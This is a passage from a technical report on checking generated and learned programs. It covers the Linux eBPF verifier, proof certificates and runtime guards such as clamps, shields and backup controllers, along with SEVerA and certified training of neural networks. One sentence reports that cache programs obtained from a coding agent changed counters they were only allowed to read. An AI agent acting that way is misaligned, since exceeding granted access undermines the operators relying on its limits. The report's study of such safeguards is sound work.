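In a harder version of the task, the scheduler also chose among regions, and Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. Vulcan uses one function to decide whether to move the job and another to decide where, so the first can't take into account how attractive a particular region looks. On 32 cache settings, different from those in the first comparison, Vulcan beat all nine existing methods on two and came in the top three on 13.

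### How Linux checks an array index

Anvil prevents memory errors by removing pointers. Linux's eBPF system allows pointers but checks how each program uses them. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. Before the kernel loads a program, a static analyser called the verifier must prove that every memory access is safe and that the program terminates.

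*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the verifier tracks values. A program has 11 registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. For each register, the verifier keeps four intervals, covering signed and unsigned readings of all 64 bits and of the lower 32. It also records which bits are known to be 0 and which are known to be 1. At a branch, it follows each possible path separately instead of merging the results.

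Suppose a table has 16 entries of four bytes each, 64 bytes in all, and a program takes an index into it from one byte of a network packet. The verifier would proceed as follows:

1. One byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, so the index lies in [0, 255].
2. The program exits if the index is greater than 15. On the path that continues, the index lies in [0, 15].
3. The program multiplies the index by 4 to find the entry's position, which lies in [0, 60].
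4. It reads four bytes from that position. The last of them is at most byte 63, the final byte of the table, so the access is safe.

If the programmer had written "greater than 16", the position could be 64, just past the end of the table, and the verifier would reject the program.

### Generated programs and the verifier

PolicySmith, an earlier system from the group behind Vulcan, used the verifier to screen generated code. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100 programs for congestion control. Such a program sets the congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in transit. Each program had to pass the verifier before it could run inside the kernel as an eBPF program.

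Of the programs, 63% passed the verifier on the first attempt, and another 19% passed after the model received the error message. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel does not allow in these programs, and missing checks for division by zero. These figures show that a search can use the verifier as a filter, but the study did not separate unsafe programs from safe ones that the verifier could not prove safe.

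The verifier does reject safe programs, often because of the dependency problem. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records consecutively into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte n and takes at most 800 − n bytes, so it can't extend past byte 800. The verifier computes [0, 800] for both the second record's starting position and its length, adds them to get [0, 1600], and rejects the program because 1600 is more than 800.

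A rejected program can be hard to repair because the verifier checks compiled instructions, leaving the programmer to work out which line of the original code caused the problem (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025, *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*). The instruction named in the error may also come long after the point where the verifier lost information it needed. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a tool that finds this earlier point raised the number of programs a language model could repair in one attempt from 22 to 38 out of 75.

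### Languages that produce only acceptable programs

Solleza and colleagues argue that languages for kernel programs should be designed so that every valid program passes the verifier. A compiler could generate many versions of a program and submit each to the verifier, but this is slow. The compiler could instead use a model of the verifier's rules to predict whether a version will pass. A hand-written model may be wrong, and one extracted from the verifier's source code is too large to consult for every program.

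They propose starting from a small set of operations that must run in the kernel, such as reading a network measurement. The language's developers write a minimal eBPF function for each operation and test it against the verifier in advance. The compiler can then always fall back on these functions and put the remaining code outside the kernel, where the verifier's limits don't apply. For congestion control, the minimal function would report measurements such as the round-trip time, and an ordinary program would do the calculations.

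This design avoids false rejections, but constantly sending data out of the kernel is slow, so the compiler has to move more work into the kernel wherever the verifier will accept it. Solleza and colleagues report early results for system-monitoring queries but do not test the idea on generated congestion-control programs.

### Letting the program bring its own proof

Another way to address false rejections is to keep the verifier's simple intervals but let the user supply a proof where the intervals fail. Cai and colleagues describe two such systems. The verifier outputs the condition P under which the program reaches the access, and the safety condition C. A solver outside the kernel must then prove that "P and not C" is impossible. For the two records, P is 0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and C is n + (800 − n) ≤ 800. In the proof, n and −n cancel, leaving 800 ≤ 800.

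The kernel checks each step of the proof itself, so it does not rely on the solver being correct. Checking a proof is much simpler than searching for one. These systems have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

But the kernel does have to trust the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing one, including false algebraic rules and steps it accepted without checking. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if "P and not C" is impossible. In their tests, Keel accepted every valid certificate that the old checker accepted, plus 16 more, and ran 1.3 times as fast. Its guarantee still depends on the C compiler and on the code that writes down P and C.

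### Verifying the verifier

The verifier's range tracking has contained errors too. If the verifier computes an interval that is too narrow, it may accept an index that points outside the table, and a hostile program could read or change the kernel's memory. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites earlier security holes caused by faulty verification, including one from 2020 that let users gain unauthorized privileges.

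Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier correct. The 2021 work covered arithmetic on partly known bits and gave Linux a new multiplication routine. Linux 6.18 replaced that routine with the one from *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026), which has a machine-checked proof. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, the tool Agni has proved the range rules for arithmetic and branches sound in kernels up to version 7.1-rc1. These proofs do not cover the whole verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) called proving all of it correct an open research problem, partly because the code changes with every release.

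Even with a correct soundness proof, an older version of the verifier had a serious fault. It could reject a safe program because of a supposed error in code that never runs. Suppose the recorded bits show that a register holds exactly 15, while its interval is [0, 15]. If the program tests whether the register is at most 10, the "yes" branch can never run. The older verifier used only the interval, so it entered that branch and narrowed the interval to [0, 10]. Combining this with the recorded bits gave the impossible interval [15, 10]. Instead of abandoning the branch, the verifier reset the register to "any value" and kept checking the branch.

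Agni's proof did not rule out this fault, because it covers only values that satisfy all the recorded facts. No values do so on an impossible branch, so the statement is trivially true there, as it is in the rolling proofs for slabs thinner than their target. The fault did not let unsafe programs through, but after a restart the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking system, and an entire computer cluster lost its connections.

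Vishwanathan and colleagues fixed the problem with a fast test for contradictions. Suppose the interval is [5, 11] and the recorded bits allow only 4 and 12. The bits rule out 5, and the next number they allow is 12, which is above the interval. No value fits both the interval and the bits, so the verifier can drop the branch. The test added 1.48% to the verifier's work on average, and Linux has adopted the function that finds the next allowed number.

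In *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier*, Khalili and Cauli (2026) examined a separate verifier for DPDK, a toolkit for fast network processing. They had a language model write tests for 27 range-tracking functions and ran the tests through existing verification tools. The tests checked only that a range's minimum never exceeds its maximum, but exposed more than 15 bugs.

One bug arose because the verifier's division code treated numbers as signed, while DPDK, which runs the programs, always divides them as unsigned. For example, −10 divided by 2 is −5 in signed arithmetic, but the same 64 bits read as an unsigned number and divided by 2 give about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Both calculations can produce an interval whose lower bound is no greater than its upper bound, so checking the order of the bounds could not reveal the mismatch by itself. The tools found the bug only because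 one particular signed division overflows. Even with correct range tracking, safety depends on the later translation into machine code, as *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) notes.

### Safe memory and sensible decisions

The PolicySmith programs that passed the verifier performed very differently on the same simulated network link. They used between 23% and 98% of its capacity, and their average queueing delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. The verifier had established that they would not corrupt the kernel's memory, but that is little evidence of how well they would control traffic.

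The verifier limits a number when the program uses it as a position or a length in memory. A PolicySmith program stores its congestion window for another part of the kernel to read, and that number can be any value that fits in the field. The verifier would accept a window of zero or four billion bytes. But for some other types of program, Linux requires the return value to lie in a small range, such as 0 to 1, so the same interval analysis can also bound a program's decision.

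A designer could use the array check for this purpose by storing the permitted window sizes, say 16 of them, in a fixed table. The generated function returns an index, and trusted code in the same eBPF program looks up the window. The verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that the index lies in [0, 15], so the window must be one of the 16. This guarantee holds only if the generated code has no other way to set the window and nothing can change the table.

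Dwivedula and colleagues suggest a related extension to Vulcan, in which a program would return one of a fixed set of actions instead of a number. This suits choices such as which type of machine to rent, but works less well for finer settings. A table of waiting times from 1 to 120 seconds in millisecond steps, for example, would need 119,001 entries. For those settings, it is simpler to let the program compute a number and check its interval against the declared bounds.

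## Is a runtime guard as good as a proof?

A runtime guard corrects a program's output every time the program runs, instead of checking its interval beforehand. The simplest guard, called a clamp, clips the output y to the declared bounds l and u by computing min(max(y, l), u). It works on every program, including those that no checker can analyse, and interval analysis can then prove the bound without examining the program.

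This proof depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false: y is a number, the program returns it, l is no greater than u, and nothing changes the result afterwards.

### When a clamp lets a bad value through

Every comparison with NaN is false, so the result of clamping NaN depends on how the clamp is written. Python's built-in max returns its first argument unless the second is greater, and min returns its first unless the second is smaller, so both return the first argument if either one is NaN. With bounds of 0 and 50, four ways of writing the clamp agree on all ordinary numbers but not on NaN.

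| Python expression | Result when y is NaN |
|---|---|
| min(max(y, 0), 50) | NaN |
| min(50, max(y, 0)) | 50 |
| min(max(0, y), 50) | 0 |
| min(50, max(0, y)) | 0 |

Given NaN, NumPy's clip function returns NaN, while C's fmax and fmin ignore a NaN argument and so give 0, whatever the order of the arguments. A result of 0 or 50 is within the bounds but has nothing to do with what the program was calculating. Testing for NaN first and returning a deliberately chosen default is safer.

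If the program raises an exception, as some of the rolling controllers did, the clamp never receives a value. The guard can catch the exception and return the default. An endless loop is harder to handle because the guard's code never runs. A separate process or a hardware timer has to stop the program at a deadline.

When bounds depend on the input, the lower bound can exceed the upper bound. For the 5 mm slab with a 15 mm target, the lower bound l is 0 and the upper bound u is −10 mm, so the clamp returns −10. The expression max(min(y, u), l) is equivalent to the clamp whenever l ≤ u, but here it returns 0.

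Code that runs after the clamp can undo it. With bounds of 0 and 49.5, a clamped value of 49.5 becomes 50 if the next line rounds it to a whole number. The candidate program can also interfere with the guard if both run in the same process. A Python program can redefine min and max for all the code around it, and some of the cache programs that Dwivedula and colleagues obtained from a coding agent changed counters they were only supposed to read. The clamp should therefore be the last step before the output takes effect, in code that the candidate cannot modify.

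### Masks, shields and backup controllers

A clamp keeps an output between a minimum and a maximum. Other guards enforce a set of permitted outputs that changes with the state of the system. Most research on these guards comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. When the controller chooses among separate actions, the shield can be a mask, like the one in the rolling study. When the controller sets a continuous quantity, the shield can be a projection, which returns the nearest permitted value. A clamp is the projection onto a single interval. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires a shield to leave every permitted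 action unchanged.

Some shields also check that the system can stay safe after the action. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, use one for a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. The controller chooses a torque between −15 and 15 twenty times a second. The shield simulates the proposed torque for one step, then up to 100 further steps under a backup controller that pushes back in proportion to the angle. If the pendulum would leave the permitted range at any point, the shield applies the backup controller's torque instead.

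Suppose the pendulum leans 0.8 radians and is falling at 2 radians per second, and the controller proposes a torque of 0. A clamp would accept that torque. Under Hamilton and colleagues' equations, the next angle would be 0.93, which is still permitted, but the backup controller would then act too late and the angle would reach 1.01 one step later. So the guard applies the backup's torque of about −8.1 immediately, and the lean peaks at about 0.89.

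Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Designers must devise a separate switching rule for each system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

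The table compares what each guard depends on and what it costs.

| Guard | What must be correct | Delay at each decision | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | The bounds and the handling of NaN and exceptions | Two comparisons | None while outputs are in range |
| Mask | The rule for permitted actions | Grows with the number of actions | Blocks good actions if the rule is too strict |
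| Projection | The permitted set and the optimiser | An optimisation problem, except in simple cases | Can hold the system at the edge of the safe set |
| Rejection with a fallback | The test and the fallback | Several attempts in the worst case | The fallback may do the task badly |
| Shield with a precomputed safe set | The model, the state readings and the set | A prediction and a membership test | Blocks safe actions if the set is too small |
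| Backup controller with simulation | The model, the state readings, the backup and the switching rule | Up to about 100 simulated steps for the pendulum | The backup usually performs worse |

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of guard on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. No guarded controller broke the safety rules, while unguarded controllers still broke them after their training had levelled off. On the drone, replacing each unsafe action with a random safe one gave the highest average reward among the guards and needed the fewest interventions. With projection, small numerical errors could leave the optimiser without a solution, and the drone tended to end up at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remained for the next step.

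These guarantees require a model that covers every possible disturbance and sensors that measure the state to within a known error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield can fail to keep a system safe if it treats estimated probabilities as exact. Other shields only limit the risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), masks with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 still allowed a small number of violations.

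A guard that is too cautious also reduces performance. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the high-performance controller in a Simplex system can operate only where the designer has certified that the backup controller can recover. They enlarge this region by choosing among several backup controllers while the system runs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier approach, in which the backup controller passes information to the high-performance controller to reduce unnecessary switches.

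### SEVerA: a guard inside a proof

Banerjee and colleagues combine rejection and a fallback with a proof. The programs that their system, SEVerA, generates call neural networks and language models, whose outputs a verifier cannot predict. SEVerA works in four stages:

1. A language model called the planner attaches a contract to each kind of model call. The contract states which inputs the call accepts and what must be true of its output. The planner also writes a fallback that does not use the model.
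2. The planner writes a complete program containing these guarded calls in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
3. Dafny tries to prove that every fallback meets its contract and that the whole program meets the user's specification. If a proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again.
4. Training adjusts the parameters of the networks to improve the program's reward.

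When the finished program makes a guarded call, the model generates an output and ordinary code tests it against the contract. If the output fails, the model receives the conditions it broke and tries again. After five failures, a fallback that Dafny has verified supplies the output. Every output has therefore either passed the test or come from the verified fallback, whatever the model's parameters are. Training can't invalidate the proof, so nobody has to repeat it afterwards.

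For output bounds, the contract takes l and u with l ≤ u and requires a result between them. The fallback clamps the last rejected value y to min(max(l, y), u).

In one example, Banerjee and colleagues start from noisy measurements of √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0. The user knows only that the function is at least x^0.8 for x up to 1 and at least √x above that. One candidate was ax + b, with guards keeping a and b in [0, 1]. Dafny correctly rejected it, because a and b could both be 0. Another was a × x^d, with a in [1, 1.5] and d in [0.5, 0.8]. For x between 0 and 1, lowering the exponent raises the result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, x^d is at least √x because d is at least 0.5. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, preserves both bounds, so the specification holds for every a and d the guards allow. Training then chose a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

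The guards in this program restrict two numbers inside the formula, and the proof shows that this bounds the output. Clamping the output of ax + b would also enforce the bounds, but wherever the clamp acted, the output would equal the bound whatever the data. After training, the two guarded calls return constants that already satisfy their contracts, so the guards don't change them.

The proof assumes that the contracts of library functions and axioms such as the interval rule for multiplication are correct, but SEVerA does not check them. For example, someone might wrongly declare that x^d never exceeds 1 for x below 1. Since 0.5^(−1) is 2, Dafny could then accept a program that breaks its bounds. Banerjee and colleagues also trust the tool that translates Dafny into Python.

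NaN falls outside the proof because Dafny's real numbers do not include it. The contract for max requires a result at least as large as both arguments, which is impossible when one of them is NaN. If a network returned NaN, the test would reject it, but the fallback could fail. With Python's built-in functions, the clamp would return l, but with NumPy's minimum and maximum, it would return NaN.

Three of the four evaluations used language models. In program verification, the model had to add proof annotations to Dafny programs without changing the programs. In customer service, its calls to software tools had to follow company policy. In school mathematics, it had to turn word problems into formulas that followed a fixed grammar. SEVerA's outputs never broke these rules.

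| Task | Success, SEVerA | Success, best earlier method | Rule violations, plain language model | Fallback used by SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program verification, HumanEvalDafny | 97.0% | 86.9% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Program verification, DafnyBench | 89.1% | 81.6% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 53.6% | 42.2% | 76.3% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 52.6% | 39.4% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
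| School mathematics | 66.0% | 44.7% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

The fallbacks satisfy the rules but seldom complete the task. In customer service, the fallback transfers the customer to a human agent, and in mathematics it returns 0. Used alone, the fallbacks succeeded on at most 5.4% of cases, except on DafnyBench, where 29.3% of the programs needed no annotations. When the model was not told which conditions it had broken, use of the fallback on HumanEvalDafny rose from 5.1% to 9.1% and success fell from 97.0% to 88.8%. The guarded system took 18.2 seconds per program on that benchmark, compared with 9.8 for a plain language model.

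The fourth evaluation, symbolic regression with known bounds, is the closest to this report's subject. It used 35 formulas at two noise levels, with 600 training points and 400 test points each. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of the 35. PySR, a genetic programming tool, broke the bounds on the test points for 22 formulas at each noise level. LLM-SR, which uses a language model to write formulas, broke them for 11 at the lower noise level and 12 at the higher.

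SEVerA also fitted the test data better. At the lower noise level, its average normalised error was 0.059 against 0.311 for PySR, and 0.020 against 0.158 for LLM-SR. Each average includes only formulas for which the other method stayed within the bounds, so the comparison with PySR covers at most 13 formulas. The planner also saw the bounds and three worked examples, so the guards may not explain the gain in accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues give no fallback rate for this task.

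### How a guard changes a search

When the correct value lies within the bounds, a clamp can only bring an output closer to it. If the correct value is 48 and the upper bound is 50, the clamp turns an output of 700 into 50 and cuts the error from 652 to 2. This helps when the program is in use, but during a search it hides how wrong the program is, because outputs of 60, 700 and a million all get the same score.

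Reinforcement learning researchers call this action aliasing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes how a projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they earn identical returns. Neural networks learn from small changes in reward, but here small changes in the action don't change the reward. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning can stop. A program search is less likely to stall completely, because a single edit can bring an output back into range.

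*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the permitted set. With an upper bound of 50, outputs of 60 and 700 would incur penalties proportional to 10 and 650. Haider and colleagues penalize formulas in a similar way, but they use the computed interval, which covers all permitted inputs. A penalty based on the guard's corrections covers only the inputs that the search has tried.

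A controller may also come to depend on the guard. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers for the pendulum and for spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, then tested them with the guard on and off. The table shows the share of successful trials for one learning algorithm and the simulating guard described above, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Guard on | Guard off |
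|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In two-dimensional docking, success fell from 92% to 34% without the guard. The guard enforces a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target, so a controller can probably succeed by thrusting towards the target and leaving the guard to brake. Penalising violations reduced this reliance but also lowered success with the guard on. In three dimensions, the penalty improved both results. Even with the same settings, only some training runs produced this reliance. Controllers trained without a guard and penalised for violations were consistently among the best when tested without one.

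Reliance on a guard does less harm if the guard is a permanent part of the system. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Training with a guard let it wait longer, which reduced the number of control steps by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. But in a variant with a fixed waiting time, the guard intervened on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps, so a good score for such a system is weak evidence that the learned controller works well on its own.

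These measurements come from neural controllers, and programs found by search may rely on the guard more or less often. Researchers can measure this by recording each time the guard intervenes and by testing the best programs in simulation with the guard off. The evaluator in the rolling study clipped every action, so its rewards alone could not show whether programs relied on the clipping.

### What a proof adds to a clamp

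A clamp covers far more programs than a proof does. It would have kept the height reduction between 0 and 50 mm for all 174 rolling controllers, if each returned a number, while interval analysis confirmed that bound for only 45% of them. A clamp with fixed bounds also works on inputs outside D, where a proof guarantees nothing. The guarantees of shields and backup controllers are also limited to certain inputs, because their models and safe sets cover only certain states.

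A proof takes time only once, before the program runs, but a guard adds time to every decision. A guard that makes two comparisons adds a negligible amount for almost any program. One that simulates 100 steps may be acceptable for a machine that acts once a second, but not for a cache that makes millions of decisions a second.

A failed proof can also produce a counterexample before anyone uses the program, such as x = 0.99 for the two-operation version of 2^x, whereas a guard detects a fault only when a bad output occurs. A plain clamp then hides the fault, because an operator who sees a setting of 50 cannot tell whether the program calculated 50 or 700. Recording the input and the original output solves this, and the record can be more useful than a checker's verdict of "unknown".

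If a checker proves that f(x) lies between l and u for every x in D, the clamp never changes the output on those inputs. The program's score in the search then reflects its own output, and removing the clamp later is safe for inputs in D.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using guards alongside verification when complete verification isn't feasible. For a program with a proof, a guard can check the inputs as well as the output. It runs the program when x is in D and otherwise runs a backup verified for a wider range. This input check would have caught the 60 mm limit that crashed some of the rolling controllers.

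## How do bounds for neural networks compare with bounds for programs?

Many of the guards described above surround neural networks, whose outputs are hard to predict. Researchers have also built tools that prove bounds for the networks themselves, starting from the same interval rules as the checks for programs. But a network can repeat a few simple operations millions of times, so plain intervals soon become too wide.

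A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one such sum with its ReLU, and the parameters are all the weights and constants.

### Intervals, layer by layer

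Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the table of weights, b holds the constants, and |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new bounds. Bounding a network this way takes about twice as much computation as running it.

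The dependency problem can grow with every layer. Suppose one layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y, and the next recovers the inputs as (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. If x and y lie in [−1, 1], then u and v lie in [−2, 2], and the computed interval for the recovered x is also [−2, 2], twice as wide as it should be. After ten such pairs of layers, the interval is 1,024 times too wide, even though the network's outputs equal its inputs.

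### Straight lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. It replaces every ReLU with two straight lines, one never above the function and one never below it.

The small network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has an exact output range of [0, 1] for x in [−1, 1]. When x is negative, the second term is 0 and y rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, the two terms differ by exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term by [0, 2] and the second by [0, 1], so its bound on their difference is [−1, 2].

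With straight lines, the calculation goes as follows:

1. x + 1 is never negative here, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1.
2. ReLU(x) is at least x. Therefore y is at most (x + 1) − x = 1.
3. ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at −1 and 1. Therefore y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0.

The bound is [0, 1], which is exact. It improves on the interval result because x cancels in step 2 before the tool substitutes any numbers.

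CROWN, published in 2018, bounds the outputs of whole neural networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line that bounds it from above or below, depending on the sign of the number that multiplies the ReLU. Once it reaches the inputs, it has a single linear expression in which each input occurs once, so interval arithmetic gives that expression's exact range.

The lower line can be any αx with α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper bound on y is 2 − α, so α = 1 is best and α = 0 gives no improvement over intervals. The original CROWN picks α by a fixed rule, which sets it to 0 whenever the negative part of the interval is longer than the positive part. With x in [−1, 0.9], that rule gives an upper bound of 1.9, although y still never exceeds 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts α step by step to improve the bound.

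### Splitting the problem

Even the best linear bounds on each ReLU can overestimate the output range when several ReLUs interact. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1] clips x to the range [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1], and the best linear bounds give [−0.25, 0.75].

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs return 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x, and linear relaxation gives [0, 0.5]. Together, the cases give [0, 0.5], the true range. In general, the tool bounds each case, sets aside those it has proved, and splits the rest again. For a ReLU network, this eventually proves or disproves every property in exact arithmetic, but n undecided ReLUs can produce 2^n cases.

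Tools for networks with few inputs usually split the input ranges, as in the subdivision of x(1 − x). Tools for networks with thousands of inputs split on the sign of a neuron's sum s instead. The inputs that satisfy s ≤ 0 seldom form a box, so a tool usually can't enforce this condition by shrinking the input ranges. β-CROWN adds −βs, with β ≥ 0, to a linear upper bound on the output y. The bound stays valid because −βs is never negative when s ≤ 0. The right β can lower the bound's maximum over the whole input box.

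The yearly competition for these tools shows how much lines and splitting each contribute. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. One test, ACAS Xu, has 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The tools had 116 seconds for each of the 186 properties, 139 of which are true.

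| Tool | Method | True properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | Optimised lines, no splitting | 54 |
| Agate | Intervals, splitting the inputs | 85 |
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised lines and splitting | 139 |

Agate proved nothing on most of the image networks it attempted. On three properties that it did prove, it took between 38 and 97 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took less than 2 seconds. Agate is an early and unfinished tool, so a better implementation of intervals with splitting might do somewhat better.

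### Training a network to be easy to bound

A network's bounds depend on how it is built, as a formula's do on how it is written. The clipping function above can also be written as 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)). Plain intervals then give [0, 1] for the inner ReLU, [0, 0.5] for the outer one and [0, 0.5] for the result, which is exact without lines or splitting. Certified training moves a network towards weights of this kind.

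Most research on bounds for neural networks concerns image classifiers. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The researcher allows every pixel to change by a small amount and asks whether the correct class must still score highest. Proving this requires an output bound showing that the correct score minus each other score stays above 0. The input range is a small box around one image, so each proof covers that image and its near copies.

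Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how certified training adds a second loss, computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow. The original method minimises

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the intervals).

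Training starts with κ = 1 and a box of almost no width, then lowers κ to 0 and widens the box to full size over many rounds.

Haider and colleagues added a similar penalty to their search for formulas, and it also grew with the computed interval. Network training can calculate how each weight affects the interval and adjust all the weights at once to narrow it, whereas a program search proposes an edit and then checks whether the interval became narrower.

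Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. One explanation they cite is that tighter relaxations make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

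The best recent methods give up soundness during training. SABR passes a smaller box of inputs through the network than the final guarantee must cover. MTL-IBP combines the interval loss with the loss on images altered by an attack. Neither loss proves anything about the finished network, so a sound verifier has to check it afterwards. The same check is needed for a program found by a search that uses penalties.

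### What certified training costs

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, each checked on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A change of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 2. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proved no permitted change would cause it to classify differently.

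| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

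Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy with the guarantee is therefore roughly 10 percentage points lower for the smaller change and nearly 40 points lower for the larger one. Part of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the verifier. For the wide network at 2/255, the true figure could be as high as 74.6% if the property held in every case where the verifier timed out.

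Progress on the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy has been slower than it seemed. Researchers usually tuned each method to one compromise between the two and then compared single results. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned the main methods across the whole range of compromises, many older methods did better than originally reported, and the gains from recent methods were smaller, especially for larger permitted input changes. SABR generally did better when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

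Melis and colleagues train one network against attacks and a second to imitate the first one's scores, using intervals to bound the second network's outputs. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over a method that imitated the first network's internal features.

Constraints similarly worsened the results of the search for formulas. In both fields, it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from requiring the property itself and how much comes from the loose bounds and the harder search.

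### What intervals can never prove

Mathematicians have asked whether better training could make plain intervals sufficient. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a box and any error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function within that tolerance and has almost exact interval bounds. However, that network may be enormous, and training may not find it.

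The same three researchers later proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem because a designer who fixes the tolerance first can find a suitable network, but no single network lets interval analysis prove every true statement, however tight. Similarly, subdivision could never prove the exact maximum of x(1 − x).

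Linear relaxation can also give loose bounds. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs in [0, 1], the true upper bound is 1. Intervals give 2, and linear relaxation gives 1.5, because it bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2 and therefore the total by (x + y + 1)/2. Rewriting the network cannot fully solve this, because Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev proved in 2024 that no ReLU network for functions such as max(x, y) gets exact bounds on every box from a relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

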